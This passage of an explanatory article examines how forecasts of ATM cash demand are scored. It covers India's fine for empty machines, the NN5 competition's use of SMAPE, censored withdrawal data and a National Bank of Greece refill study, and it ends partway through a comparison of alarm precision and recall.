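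Cash shortages probably hit the same people repeatedly, because demand for cash follows a regular pattern. At the Kenyan shops, transactions peaked in the first week of the month, when employers pay salaries, and on market days in the villages. An agent who underestimates payday demand will disappoint the same workers month after month. This effect is limited, because the least patient customers leave first and those who remain may have personal reasons to put up with an unreliable agent.

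Average pinball loss is the same whether two shortfalls of 4,000 come in successive weeks or half a year apart. If two forecasts have similar scores, the one whose shortfalls are further apart and affect different customers will probably cost the agent less.

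## India's fine for empty cash machines

A bank in India knows part of its shortage cost, because the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) fines it ₹10,000 for each machine that is out of cash for more than ten hours in a month. The fine is the same whether the machine is empty for eleven hours or three hundred. Pinball loss does not match this fine, because it penalizes every unit of shortfall equally.

### Who reports and who pays

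The RBI's *Monitoring of Availability of Cash in ATMs*, a circular dated 10 August 2021, announced the fine from 1 October 2021. Within five days of the end of each month, banks had to send the RBI a system-generated statement of how long their machines had been without cash. For *white-label* machines, which non-bank companies run under their own brands, the RBI fined the bank that supplied the cash and let that bank decide whether to recover the money from the operator. Appeals could succeed only if the cause was beyond the bank's control, such as a strike or a lockdown.

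The Confederation of ATM Industry (CATMi) objected within days. According to Money9's *CATMi protests RBI’s new penalty rule on ATMs with no cash* (2021), it complained that the RBI had not consulted it, and that the fine fell on banks although outside companies managed 60–70% of the machines. ₹2,000 notes were also scarce, so a full machine held less money. A machine with room for 8,000 notes holds ₹4 million in ₹500 notes but only ₹800,000 in ₹100 notes.

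CATMi's strongest objection is that the Home Ministry did not let cash vans move after 4 p.m. in rural areas or after 6 p.m. in semi-urban ones. If a village machine runs out at 5 p.m. and the van comes at 8 the next morning, the machine has been empty for 15 hours. That single cash-out exceeds the ten-hour allowance and is enough for a fine.

BloombergQuint's *Cash-Out At ATMs* (2021) reports that banks and operators also warned that the rules could lead to fewer machines, particularly in remote areas. The fine was already in effect in October 2021, when a deputy governor said the RBI was reviewing it in light of the banks' comments, according to Business Standard's *Reviewing scheme to penalise banks for dry ATMs, says RBI* (2021).

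After the review, the RBI's *Master Direction* (2025) still imposed the fine under the 2021 circular. The RBI's *Master Direction on Incentives for Currency Distribution and Exchange* (2026) replaced the circular but kept the ten-hour limit and the amount. It also applies the fine to white-label operators. When the RBI first issued it in April 2026, it kept the old five-day deadline for submitting statements. Since an update in May, banks and operators have had until the end of the following month, but an auditor must check their statements.

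A separate Direction of 27 November 2026 withdrew 17 older circulars on cash withdrawals, according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). *Running Out Of Free ATM Transactions?* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the Direction as covering what customers pay and when banks must alert them, so the fine for empty machines presumably still applies.

### The eleventh hour

Let $T$ be the number of hours in a month that a machine has no cash. The expected fine is

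$$10{,}000 \cdot P(T > 10).$$

The fine is ₹10,000 once a machine has been empty for more than ten hours in a month, and it doesn't rise with further hours or with the number of customers who find the machine empty. Suppose a machine runs out of cash twelve times in a year, for eight hours each time. The fines for those 96 hours depend on how the cash-outs are spread across the months.

| Timing of the twelve cash-outs | Months with a fine | Fines for the year |
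|---|---|---|
| One in every month | 0 | ₹0 |
| Two in each of six months | 6 | ₹60,000 |
| All in one month | 1 | ₹10,000 |

If every cash-out leaves the same amount of demand unmet, MAE has the same value in all three rows, and so does pinball loss. Customers would probably mind the cash-outs in the last row most, yet they cost the bank a sixth as much as those in the middle row. The fine also depends on the date. A machine that is empty from 2 p.m. on the last day of a month until 10 a.m. the next day is empty for ten hours in each month, so it incurs no fine.

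Hours without cash are also a poor guide to the size of the shortfall. Suppose a van refills a machine at 6 every morning and customers withdraw money at a steady rate until 10 at night. If demand is 1% higher than the load, the machine runs out at about 9.50 p.m. and stays empty for just over eight hours, mostly while people are asleep. Two such days in a month bring a fine. A single day with demand 14% above the load leaves the machine empty for just under ten hours and brings no fine, although the unmet demand is seven times that of the other two days combined.

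This assumes that night hours count. The 2021 circular defined a cash-out as a customer being unable to withdraw cash, which might exclude hours when nobody comes. But the RBI now asks for the total hours a machine was not working for lack of cash, so night hours probably count.

### Forecasting the ten-hour limit

The bank therefore needs to forecast the probability that a machine's total empty time will pass ten hours before the month ends. One way to score such a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the machine passes the limit and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64 when the machine passes the limit and 0.04 when it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating the true probability.

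Forecasting hours has one advantage over forecasting demand, which is that the bank can check its forecasts of $T$ without estimating unmet demand. A machine's records can show when it ran out and when the next cash arrived.

The fine is large compared with the cost of idle cash. At 7% a year, ₹10,000 covers a month's interest on about ₹1.7 million. But extra cash only lowers the chance of a fine, so its cost should be compared with the expected saving in fines. Holding another ₹100,000 for a month costs about ₹583, which is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a fine by more than 5.8 percentage points.

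In the example with the morning van, suppose daily demand is independent from day to day and normally distributed, with mean ₹300,000 and standard deviation ₹60,000. A bank that loads the 0.9 quantile, about ₹377,000, runs out on an average of three days in a 30-day month and has about an 84% chance of a fine. Counting only interest and the fine, the cheapest fixed daily load for the month is about ₹463,000, which is enough on 99.7% of days. Compared with the 0.9 quantile, this load adds about ₹500 a month in interest and lowers the expected fine by about ₹8,300.

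So pinball loss at a level of 0.997 would lead this bank to roughly the right load, at least if it never changes the load during the month. MAE would lead it to load ₹300,000 and almost certainly incur the fine. But the best load depends on how many hours the machine has already been empty, which the bank can see. The next table gives the cheapest load for the last day of the month, assuming for simplicity that the month ends at the 6 a.m. refill.

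| Hours without cash so far | Cheapest load for the last day | Chance that it meets all demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ₹444,000 | 99.2% |
| 5 | ₹505,000 | 99.97% |
| 11 | ₹0 | 0% |

A machine that has used none of its allowed empty hours can run out in the evening and stay within the limit. Once it has used five, running out at any time brings the fine, because it would then be empty for at least eight more hours. Demand has the same distribution in every row, so pinball loss at a single fixed level cannot give all three loads.

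### A machine past the limit

The zero in the last row is what a bank would load if it minimised only interest and the fine. Once a machine has been empty for more than ten hours in a month, refilling it doesn't reduce that month's fine. If the machine passes that limit on the 10th, not loading ₹300,000 for the remaining 20 days saves about ₹1,150 in interest, plus the cost of the vans.

A real bank also earns fees from withdrawals and wants to keep its customers, so it is unlikely to abandon a machine for three weeks. The incentive matters more when vans are scarce. Suppose three machines have been empty for 2, 9 and 14 hours this month, each will be empty for another eight hours tonight unless a van comes, and there is time for only one trip. Sending the van to the second machine saves ₹10,000. The first machine would end the night at exactly ten hours, which is within the limit, and the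 third has already incurred its fine. To minimize fines, the bank should send the van to the second machine even if the third has ten times as many customers.

A charge for every hour beyond the tenth would remove this incentive, because the bank would save money by refilling the third machine too. The charge would still depend on how long a machine was empty rather than on how many people couldn't withdraw cash.

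### Who bears the cost of an empty machine

A bank pays no fine if a city machine is empty for nine hours and turns away 540 customers, at 60 an hour, but it pays ₹10,000 if a village machine is empty for eleven hours and turns away five. That is ₹2,000 per person. If each refused withdrawal costs the bank ₹20 in lost fees, the fine equals the loss from 500 refusals, far more than the village machine will ever have in one night.

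There is a reasonable case for this imbalance. The deputy governor, T Rabi Sankar, said the aim was to keep machines working where they get less attention, mainly in rural and semi-urban areas, according to Money9's *RBI reviewing its norm on penalising banks dry ATMs* (2021). A villager may lose half a day travelling to another machine, while someone in a city can often walk to one. A shortage cost based only on the bank's own lost fees and customers would leave out that lost time. A flat fine gives a rarely used machine as much weight as a busy one. This is crude, but it may be closer to what customers lose than a charge per refused withdrawal.

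A bank can also avoid the fine by removing the machine, which leaves village customers worse off than a machine that is empty for eleven hours a month. No cash-out then appears in the bank's statement. The banks had an interest in threatening to remove machines, but the threat is believable for machines that earn little.

The fine also applies only to hours when a machine is out of cash. Hours when it is broken don't count towards the ten-hour limit, although customers can't withdraw money then either. This gives banks a reason to record an empty machine as faulty, much as some mobile-money agents blame the network when they run out of cash. The audits required since May 2026 may make that harder.

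### When the notes do not arrive

In June 2026 many Indian machines were short of cash because the industry was receiving less than it needed, a problem that better forecasts could not have fixed. The industry said it needed ₹94,000 crore (940 billion rupees) and received ₹54,000 crore, or 57%, according to *ATM से पैसे निकालना हो सकता है मुश्किल!* (वाजपेयी, 2026), a report in the Hindi edition of Business Standard. Another report in that edition (राज, 2026) gives the same percentage for April, so the amounts probably refer to that month.

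Metro Vaartha's *നോട്ട് ക്ഷാമം* (2026) attributes the trouble to operators not getting enough notes to load. A record ₹42.54 lakh crore (42.54 trillion rupees) was in circulation, according to the newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026), so India as a whole was not short of cash. Business Today's *Cash shortage at ATMs?* (2026) reports that the RBI's governor promised to supply cash to machines and branches if there was a shortage.

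To judge a forecast in such a month, the bank has to separate what it ordered from what it received. Suppose it forecasts demand of 100 and orders that much, receives 57, and customers want 104. The shortfall is 47, of which 4 comes from the forecast and 43 from failed supply. If the bank compared only the cash it received with demand, it would attribute all 47 to the forecast.

Comparing the forecast with recorded withdrawals is worse. The machine pays out 57, so the forecast of 100 appears to be 43 too high when it was 4 too low. A model trained on that record will treat the shortage as a fall in demand and recommend smaller orders the next month. The bank should therefore keep orders, deliveries and withdrawals as separate series, and treat withdrawals on days when a machine ran out as a minimum for demand.

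The 57% figure needs care for the same reason. It is the share of requested cash that operators received, which differs from the fill rate for customers. Operators' requests are themselves forecasts, and operators who expect to receive only part of an order may ask for more than they can use.

A shortage this large would also lead a bank that wants to avoid fines to fill some machines and leave others empty. Suppose it has 1,000 identical machines that each need 100 for the month, and it receives 57,000 instead of 100,000. If it gives every machine 57, all of them are empty for more than ten hours and the fines come to ₹10 million. If it fills 570 machines and leaves 430 empty, the fines come to ₹4.3 million. The total shortfall is 43,000 either way, so total pinball loss is the same, but in the second case everyone who depends on one of the 430 empty machines gets nothing all month.

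It is unclear whether a bank would have to pay those fines. The RBI accepts appeals for causes beyond the bank's control, and it gives lockdowns and strikes only as examples. A shortage of notes seems to qualify, particularly because banks draw notes from *currency chests*, storehouses that hold them on the RBI's behalf. If such appeals failed, banks would be fined for a shortage that they could not fix and that better forecasts could not prevent.

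In the autumn, banks faced a problem that forecasters could help with. Mathrubhumi's *യുപിഐ ഫീസ്* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the RBI and the finance ministry told banks to keep enough cash in their machines before a fee took effect on 15 October. The fee applied to payments above ₹2,000 through UPI, India's instant-payment system, and officials expected some people to switch to cash. Banks didn't know how much demand would rise, and they could learn little from past withdrawals because the fee was new. If a bank could get all the notes it wanted but loaded its machines for an ordinary October, the resulting cash-outs would have been due to its forecast alone.

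## The NN5 competition: cash machines scored by percentage error

India's central bank counts the hours machines spend without cash, but researchers who forecast withdrawals usually measure the error in the amount, and for years they expressed it as a percentage. Much of their work uses data from NN5, a 2008 competition to forecast daily withdrawals from British cash machines. Sonnleitner, Stapf and Wulff (2024), in *Benchmarking short term forecasts of regional banknote lodgements and withdrawals*, trace the competition to research on how best to refill machines, but the organisers ranked entries by a percentage error that ignores the cost of an empty machine.

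### Fifty-six days for 111 machines

According to *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011), entrants received 735 daily totals, about two years of data, for each of 111 machines and had to forecast the next 56 days. Pritzsche (2015), in *Benchmarking of Classical and Machine-Learning Algorithms*, dates the series from 18 March 1996 to 17 May 1998, including the test days, which ran through Easter. Withdrawals depended strongly on the day of the week and rose towards the end of the month, probably because employers pay salaries then.

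The competition scored entries by SMAPE, averaged over the days and then over the machines. *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reproduces the ranking. Wildi won with 19.9%, Andrawis came second with 20.4%, and the next three entries scored between 20.5% and 21.1%. The *seasonal naive* benchmark, which repeats the last value from the same weekday, scored 28.8%, and five entries did worse. Wildi used a method that analyses the cycles in a series, while Andrawis and colleagues combined nine models picked from 140. The competition was mainly for neural networks and related methods, so some lists of results leave Wildi out and start with Andrawis.

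Differences of half a point may not mean much, because the best configurations of the 2011 review's own methods had standard errors of about 0.5 points on the same 56 days. The literature also mixes up two sets of test days. Sarveswararao and Ravi (2020), in *ATM Cash demand forecasting in an Indian Bank*, credit Andrawis with 18.95% and list later results of 18.44% and 14.71% as improvements. But the 18.95% comes from a trial on the last 56 days of the training data, and Andrawis's team scored 20.4% in the competition.

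In 2017 the individual forecasts did not seem to be public, so outsiders could not rescore them to find which entry would have cost a bank least.

### MAPE rewards forecasts that run out

For forecasts $F_t$ and demands $D_t$ over $H$ days, the two common percentage errors are

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\frac{|F_t-D_t|}{D_t}, \qquad \text{SMAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\frac{|F_t-D_t|}{(F_t+D_t)/2}.$$

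Suppose customers want either 50 or 150, with equal probability, and each unit of shortfall costs 9 while each unit of surplus costs 1. The bank loads the forecast amount.

| Forecast | MAPE | SMAPE | MAE | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 50% | 50 | 450 |
| 100 | 67% | 53% | 50 | 250 |
| 150 | 100% | 50% | 50 | 50 |

MAPE ranks the three forecasts in exactly the wrong order. With the forecast it ranks best, 50, the machine runs out half the time and costs nine times as much as with the forecast it ranks worst. This happens because MAPE divides each error by demand, so an error of 100 counts as 67% when customers want 150 but as 200% when they want 50. The percentage error can't exceed 100% for a forecast that is too low, but it has no limit for one that is too high.

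The effect is smaller when demand varies less, but minimizing MAPE still leads to loading too little cash. The example machine from the first section has mean demand of 100,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, and its MAPE is lowest for a load of about 95,700. With that load, the machine would run out on 59% of days, and the average cost would be about 98,900, compared with 79,800 for loading the mean and 35,100 for the lowest-cost load.

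### SMAPE leans the other way, sometimes

SMAPE divides the absolute error by the average of forecast and demand, so a higher forecast increases the divisor. If demand is 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of 50/75, or 67%, and a forecast of 150 has an error of 50/125, or 40%. This might suit someone who wants to avoid cash-outs, since the shortfall gets the larger penalty.

The size of that extra penalty has nothing to do with what shortfalls cost, though. For demand $D$ and an error of size $e$, SMAPE penalises the low forecast more heavily than the high one by a factor of

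$$\frac{2D+e}{2D-e}.$$

When demand is 100, SMAPE penalises a forecast that is 10 too low 1.1 times as much as one that is 10 too high. This factor rises to 1.7 for an error of 50 and reaches its maximum of 3 when the low forecast is zero. Most forecast errors are fairly small, and for those SMAPE treats the two directions almost equally. The formula leaves out interest rates, fees and lost customers, so a bank whose shortfalls cost nine times as much as its surpluses gets the same weights as a bank whose shortfalls cost twice as much.

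The lean also reverses when the forecast is fixed and demand varies, as happens for the bank once the van has left. With 100 in the machine, demand of 150 produces a shortfall of 50 and an error of 40%, while demand of 50 produces a surplus of 50 and an error of 67%. SMAPE depends only on the ratio between forecast and demand, so a forecast of half the demand scores the same as a forecast of twice the demand. Forecasts of 50 and 150 therefore tie in the table above, although one costs 450 and the other 50.

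For the example machine, the load with the lowest expected SMAPE is almost exactly 100,000. A bank that picked SMAPE because it supposedly favours high forecasts would therefore load practically the same amount as under MAE. The load that minimises cost, 125,600, has an expected SMAPE of about 26%, compared with 16% for loading the mean.

### Comparing machines of different size

Percentage errors are useful for comparing machines with different levels of demand. An average error of 2,000 is large for a machine that pays out 10,000 a day and small for one that pays out 100,000. Dividing by demand accounts for this difference, which helps a bank find the machines whose demand is hard to predict. Sarveswararao and Ravi chose SMAPE for this reason, and it also allowed the NN5 organisers to average errors over 111 machines.

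Averaging percentages is riskier when a bank wants one method for all its machines, because a small machine counts as much as a large one. Suppose method A is off by 10% at a machine that pays out 100,000 a day and by 30% at one that pays out 10,000. Method B is off by 15% and 20% at the same machines. B has the lower average percentage error, 17.5% against 20%, but its errors total 17,000 a day against 13,000 for A. If both methods err equally often in each direction, A is cheaper.

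*Scaled errors* also remove the size of the machine, without dividing by each day's demand. The usual one is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in 2006:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+H}|F_t-D_t|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|D_t-D_{t-m}|}.$$

The numerator is the MAE over the test days. The denominator is the MAE of the seasonal naive forecast over the $n$ days of past data, with $m=7$ for a weekly pattern. A MASE of 0.8 means that the errors were on average 20% smaller than those of the naive forecast on the past data. A day without withdrawals does not cause a division by zero, because the denominator is an average over the whole history.

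The choice between SMAPE and MASE can change how close two methods look. The 2017 comparison tested *exponential smoothing*, a standard method that gives recent days more weight, against a neural network trained on groups of similar machines. Their SMAPEs were nearly the same, 21.5% and 21.7%, but their MASEs were 0.86 and 0.94. The network probably made more of its errors on days with large withdrawals or large forecasts, where SMAPE divides by a larger number. Machines also tend to run out on high-demand days, so MASE is the more informative measure here.

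MASE still treats shortfalls and surpluses alike. For any one machine the denominator is the same for every forecast, so MASE ranks forecasts as MAE does. If the example machine's days are independent, the naive forecast is off by about 22,600 on average. Loading the mean then gives a MASE of 0.71, and loading the 0.9 quantile gives 1.22. The quantile looks worse than the naive forecast, even though loading it costs less than half as much as loading the mean. Dividing pinball loss by the same denominator corrects the ranking, with scores of 0.35 for the mean and 0.16 for the quantile.

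### How benchmarks score the NN5 data now

Researchers now use NN5, among many other data sets, to test *foundation models*, which learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. In this work, MASE and measures of uncertainty have largely replaced SMAPE. *Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting with Covariates via In-Context Learning* (2025) scores NN5 by MASE and by weighted quantile loss, which is pinball loss divided by total demand. "Weighted" refers to that division, not to the costs of shortfalls and surpluses.

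The largest version of Amazon's first Chronos model in that comparison has a MASE of 0.585 on the daily NN5 data and 0.938 on weekly totals. Its errors are 41% smaller than the naive forecast's for single days, but only 6% smaller for whole weeks. The weekly figure is more relevant to a bank that refills its machines once a week.

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two kinds of measure on three broader collections of forecasting tasks. Its model outputs quantiles, including 0.01 and 0.99, so a bank could use the one nearest its critical fraction. But published quantile losses usually average over several levels. A model can have a good average because it is accurate at the 0.1 quantile, an amount no bank would load, so the bank should compute the loss at its own level.

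Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, add two measures for prediction intervals on the NN5 data: *coverage*, the share of days on which demand falls inside the interval, and the interval's width. To build a 90% interval, they forecast days that the model has not trained on and find the error size that about 90% of those forecasts stay within. They then add and subtract that amount from each new forecast to get the ends of the interval.

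This procedure discards the sign of the error. If demand is symmetric around the forecast, 5% of days lie above a 90% interval, and its upper end is the 0.95 quantile of demand. But if all the large errors come from paydays, when demand exceeds the forecast, up to 10% of days may lie above the interval and none below. The interval covers 90% of days in both cases, but a bank that loads the upper end would run out of cash up to twice as often when the errors come from paydays. It could avoid this by keeping the signs and loading the forecast plus the 0.9 quantile of demand minus forecast.

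### A low forecast can look accurate

All of these measures compare the forecast with demand, but the record for a day when a machine ran out of cash is *censored*, meaning that it gives only a minimum for demand.

Suppose customers want 160 on a payday and the machine holds only 100. Recorded withdrawals are then 100, so a forecast of 100 has an error of zero, while a forecast of 160, which was exactly right, has a MAPE of 60% and a SMAPE of 46%. If the true demand were recorded, the two SMAPEs would be swapped. This mistake happens only on days when the machine runs out, which are the days when a better forecast would have been most valuable.

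Nobody can tell how often this happened in the NN5 data, because they record withdrawals but not the cash in each machine. If a machine ran out at noon, its withdrawal total for the day was still positive and looks like any other. Only failures that lasted all day are visible, and even those are ambiguous. The Vietnamese data in a later section also lack inventory records.

The 2011 review counts two kinds of gap: zeros, when nobody withdrew money that day, and days with no value at all. Together they affect about 2.5% of the data. A zero could come from an empty machine, a broken one or a locked building, and these need different treatment. If the building was locked, demand at the machine was zero, but an empty machine may have turned away hundreds of people.

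The zeros also affect the scores, because SMAPE is 200% whenever demand is zero and the forecast is not, whether the forecast was 1 or 100,000. Pritzsche treats zeros as missing in the training data. In the test days, Pritzsche keeps them and replaces missing values with zeros, to match the original competition. Each test day with zero demand and a nonzero forecast then adds 3.6 points to a machine's 56-day SMAPE. If gaps were as common in the test days as in the rest of the data, they would account for about 5 of the winner's 19.9 points. MAPE could not be computed for a machine with any zero-demand days, because it divides by demand.

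*Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) uses a version of SMAPE with a denominator that can't get too close to zero. This helps when forecast and demand are both tiny, but it hardly changes the penalty for forecasting ordinary withdrawals on a day when the machine pays out nothing.

### Filling the gaps

*Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) offers NN5 with and without its missing values. *NN5 Daily Dataset (without Missing Values)* (2020) replaces each missing value with the median for that weekday over the whole series. This keeps the weekly pattern but assumes that the missing day was ordinary, with no holiday or payday, and that demand did not drift over the two years. The 2011 review instead takes the median of the values a week and a year away, where they exist. This follows gradual changes better but uses very few days, any of which may be unusual.

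*Time series model selection with a meta-learning approach* (2019) fills gaps with the average of the whole series. This looks like the weakest choice for cash, because it ignores the day of the week. Suppose a machine pays out 80 on an average day and 120 on a typical Friday, and its record is missing for the Friday before Christmas, when customers wanted 200. The weekday median fills in 120, and the series average 80. Both are much too low, and both methods always underestimate demand when a machine is out of action because demand was unusually high.

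Another option is to leave out the worst machines. Sarveswararao and Ravi started with 100 Indian machines, dropped 60 because of gaps in their data, and filled the gaps in the other 40 with medians. If some of the gaps came from machines running out of cash, the study excluded many of the machines that most needed better forecasts.

Some models can work with gaps without having them filled in. Chronos-2, for example, takes a marker for each day that shows whether the value is known. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) found that models built from decision trees forecast shop sales best without filled-in values, while neural networks benefited from filling. But a known-or-unknown marker cannot record a minimum. If a machine ran out after dispensing 100, the user must either treat 100 as the true demand or mark the value as unknown and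 lose the information that demand was at least 100.

### Using what a cash-out reveals

Deleting the days when a machine ran out of cash can be worse than leaving them in the data. Suppose the bank loads the example machine with 100,000 every day. Recorded withdrawals then average about 92,000, which underestimates average demand by 8,000. If the bank deletes the days when the machine ran out, only days with demand below 100,000 remain, and the average falls to about 84,000.

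A better correction uses each cash-out as a lower limit. The bank assumes a shape for the distribution of demand, with density $f$ and distribution function $F$, and chooses the parameters that make its records most probable:

$$\prod_{\text{cash lasted}} f(d_t)\;\times\prod_{\text{ran out}}\bigl(1-F(q_t)\bigr).$$

Here $d_t$ is the amount withdrawn on a day when the cash lasted, and $q_t$ is the amount loaded on a day when it ran out. If demand is normally distributed and there are enough days of data, this recovers the mean of 100,000 and the standard deviation of 20,000, and therefore the correct 0.9 quantile of about 125,600.

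The 0.9 quantile depends heavily on the assumed shape of demand, because the bank has never seen a day's demand above 100,000. If high demand were twice as spread out as low demand, the records would be identical, but the quantile would be about 151,300. More data with the same load would not show which shape is right. The bank would have to load considerably more on some days, preferably chosen at random, and see how much customers take.

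The time of the cash-out can also help. If a machine loaded with 90,000 ran out at 3 p.m., and customers normally make 60% of their withdrawals by then, demand for the day was perhaps 90,000/0.6, or 150,000. This assumes that the day was typical. If workers withdrew their wages in the morning and would have stayed away in the afternoon, 150,000 is too high. A nearby machine may also have served some of the refused customers, in which case its record overstates its normal demand.

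When the forecast was below the load, withdrawals show whether demand exceeded the forecast, even if the machine ran out. If the forecast was 110,000 and the machine ran out after starting with 130,000, the forecast was at least 20,000 too low, which gives a minimum for the pinball loss. If the forecast was 150,000 and the machine ran out at 130,000, the forecast could have been too high or too low, so the bank should not count the difference of 20,000 as a surplus.

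## The National Bank of Greece: accuracy and F1 in predicting refills

A bank that draws up a delivery list every evening must know which machines will need cash the next day. A forecast can give a refill date or a yes or no for each machine, and researchers tend to score such forecasts by how often they are right. *ATM Supply Scheduling Optimization* (2025) used this approach with data from the National Bank of Greece. Its best model predicted the right refill day about 49% of the time, and the study reports 42.9% less idle cash. Whether the bank would save money depends mostly on what happened when the model predicted the wrong day.

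### Twenty-four machines for two months

The researchers trained their models on records from 2023 and tested them on the first two months of 2024. The data covered 863 machines, of which 643 had enough records to be useful, but the bank's test data included only 24 of those. The Greek banking association HBA counted 1,462 National Bank of Greece machines at the end of 2023, so the test covered less than 2% of the network.

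Each machine had its own model, which used the machine's current level and the calendar to predict how full it would be the next day. A machine goes on the delivery list when its predicted level falls to a critical threshold. The most accurate type of model was a *decision tree*, which sorts past days into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts a typical level for each group.

According to the preprint of a later peer-reviewed paper, about 49% of predictions were exactly right, 20% were off by one day, 15% by two days and 25% by more than two. These shares add up to 109%, so either at least one is wrong or the groups overlap.

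The "right" day was the day the machine actually received its next delivery, so the 49% measures how well the model reproduced the bank's own schedule. If the bank sent a van to a half-full machine, a prediction of one day later counts as wrong, even if waiting would have been sensible.

It is also hard to tell whether 49% is good, because the study does not compare its model with a simple rule. Most machines received cash every one to four days on average. If a machine gets a delivery every second day, the time until the next one alternates between one day and two, so always predicting "tomorrow" would be exactly right half the time and never more than a day off.

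### A day early and a day late

Suppose a machine holds 100,000, pays out 25,000 a day and is refilled every four days, at 60 per delivery. Refilling it a day early wastes a quarter of a delivery, or 15, plus about 4 in interest at 4% a year. Refilling it a day late saves about 22 but leaves the machine empty for a day, so customers can't withdraw 25,000. At the fee of 0.50 per 100 from the mobile-money example, the bank loses 125. The loss rises to 875 if we use that example's shortage cost of 3.50 per 100, which includes the chance that refused customers leave for good.

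Accuracy counts a refill that is a day early or a day late as one wrong prediction. If 20 refills in 100 are a day early, they cost this bank about 380, but if the same 20 are a day late, they cost about 2,100 in lost fees alone, net of the savings.

The study plots a *confusion matrix*, a table of predicted against actual days until the next delivery, and notes that the model was often one or two days early. Early predictions cost less than late ones, so this counts in the model's favour. But a model that was late equally often would have had the same accuracy, so the bank should ask for separate counts of early and late predictions. These counts matter most for predictions more than two days off, because a delivery that comes three days late may leave customers without cash for days.

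### Why the median hides the worst days

The researchers chose between models using the *median absolute error* of the predicted level, which is the value that half of the absolute errors fall below. They abbreviate it as MAE, which usually stands for *mean* absolute error. Averaged over the 24 machines, the median error was 10.7 percentage points of capacity for the decision tree and between 29 and 35 points for a neural network that also used data from earlier days.

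The study reports that the tree's average error was about a sixth of the network's. This seems to be due to a mistake in the table for the simpler models, where the "average" is always lower than the "minimum". If those two headings were swapped, the 5.03 used for the claim is the tree's error on its best machine, and the network's average error is 2.7 times the tree's.

The median doesn't depend on how large the larger half of the errors are. Suppose a model is off by 5 points on 25 ordinary days and by 50 points on five paydays. Its median absolute error is 5 and its mean absolute error is 12.5. Cutting the five payday errors to 10 points would lower the mean to 5.8 but leave the median at 5. A second model that is off by 6 points every day has a worse median than either version, although its errors are never large enough to empty a machine that keeps a modest reserve.

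Using the median also changes which forecast is best, because median absolute error is lowest at the centre of the shortest interval that contains half of all outcomes. For skewed demand, this can be very low. Suppose a machine's daily demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10,000, so that it has many quiet days and a few very busy ones. The best forecast is then about 3,500 by median absolute error, 6,900 by mean absolute error and 10,000 by squared error, while the 0.9 quantile is about 23,000. A bank that loaded 3,500 would run out on about 71% of days.

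### A shortage score of zero

Besides accuracy, the study calculates a combined score with three parts: the cost of the vans' routes, a penalty for shortages and the amount of idle cash. The shortage penalty is

$$B(t) = \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; D_i^{\text{crit}} - d_i(t)\bigr),$$

where $d_i(t)$ is the cash in machine $i$ at time $t$ and $D_i^{\text{crit}}$ is its critical threshold. The researchers gave all three parts a weight of 1. A unit of cash missing below the threshold therefore counts the same as a unit of idle cash, which is the assumption behind mean absolute error.

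The weights made no difference here because the shortage penalty was zero in both the bank's historical data and the model's results. Taken at face value, this means no machine fell below its critical level in either case. Since the bank was already avoiding shortages, the test could show only that the model was no worse at avoiding them.

The zero penalty may not show that much. The study gives no values for the critical thresholds, and if they were zero, even an empty machine would have a penalty of zero, since a machine can't hold a negative amount of cash. The researchers also filled gaps in the records by assuming that cash falls in a straight line between two recorded levels, which could hide a cash-out. If a machine is full on day 1, runs out on day 2 and stays empty until a van comes on day 4, the straight line puts it at one-third full on day 3.

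The study compares historical values with values "provided by the predictive and optimization models", but it does not describe using real withdrawals to calculate the cash levels that the new delivery dates would have produced. If the model's cash levels are its own predictions, predictions that are too low will make idle cash appear to fall even if deliveries don't change.

The 42.9% reduction in idle cash is also hard to interpret. Idle cash fell from 16.54% of capacity to 9.44%, but a machine that starts full and empties steadily is at least half full on average. Either the bank loads its machines far below capacity, or the figure measures something else, such as the cash left just before a refill.

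Even if the test truly had no cash-outs, that might not show whether the model saves money. In the example machine with a capacity of 100,000, a reduction of 7.1 percentage points frees 7,100, which earns 284 a year at 4%. If a day without cash costs 875, one extra cash-out every three years would cancel the saving. The test covered 24 machines for 60 days, or 1,440 machine-days. If those days were independent, a result of no cash-outs would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to 0.76 a year for each machine. If a cash-out costs only the 125 in fees, the saving would cover more than two a year, and a test that truly had no cash-outs would be convincing.

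### The four outcomes of an alarm

A more direct test of the model would check how well it predicts, for each machine and day, whether the machine will run out of cash the next day unless a van comes. An *alarm* is a forecast that it will. Each forecast, alarm or not, can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Machine would run out | Machine would not run out |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Caught cash-out (true positive, TP) | False alarm (false positive, FP) |
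| No alarm | Missed cash-out (false negative, FN) | Quiet day (true negative, TN) |

If a van comes to refill it, nobody sees whether the machine would have run out, but the bank can work this out afterwards by comparing the day's withdrawals with the cash in the machine before the delivery.

The usual scores are all built from these four counts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

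Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of cash-outs that the alarm catches. *F1* is their harmonic mean, which is close to the smaller of the two when they differ a lot:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

In a hypothetical example, machines would run out of cash on 50 of 1,000 machine-days. Alarm A triggers deliveries less readily than alarm B. Each delivery costs 1 and each missed cash-out costs 20.

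| | Alarm A | Alarm B | No alarms at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught cash-outs | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| Missed cash-outs | 20 | 5 | 50 |
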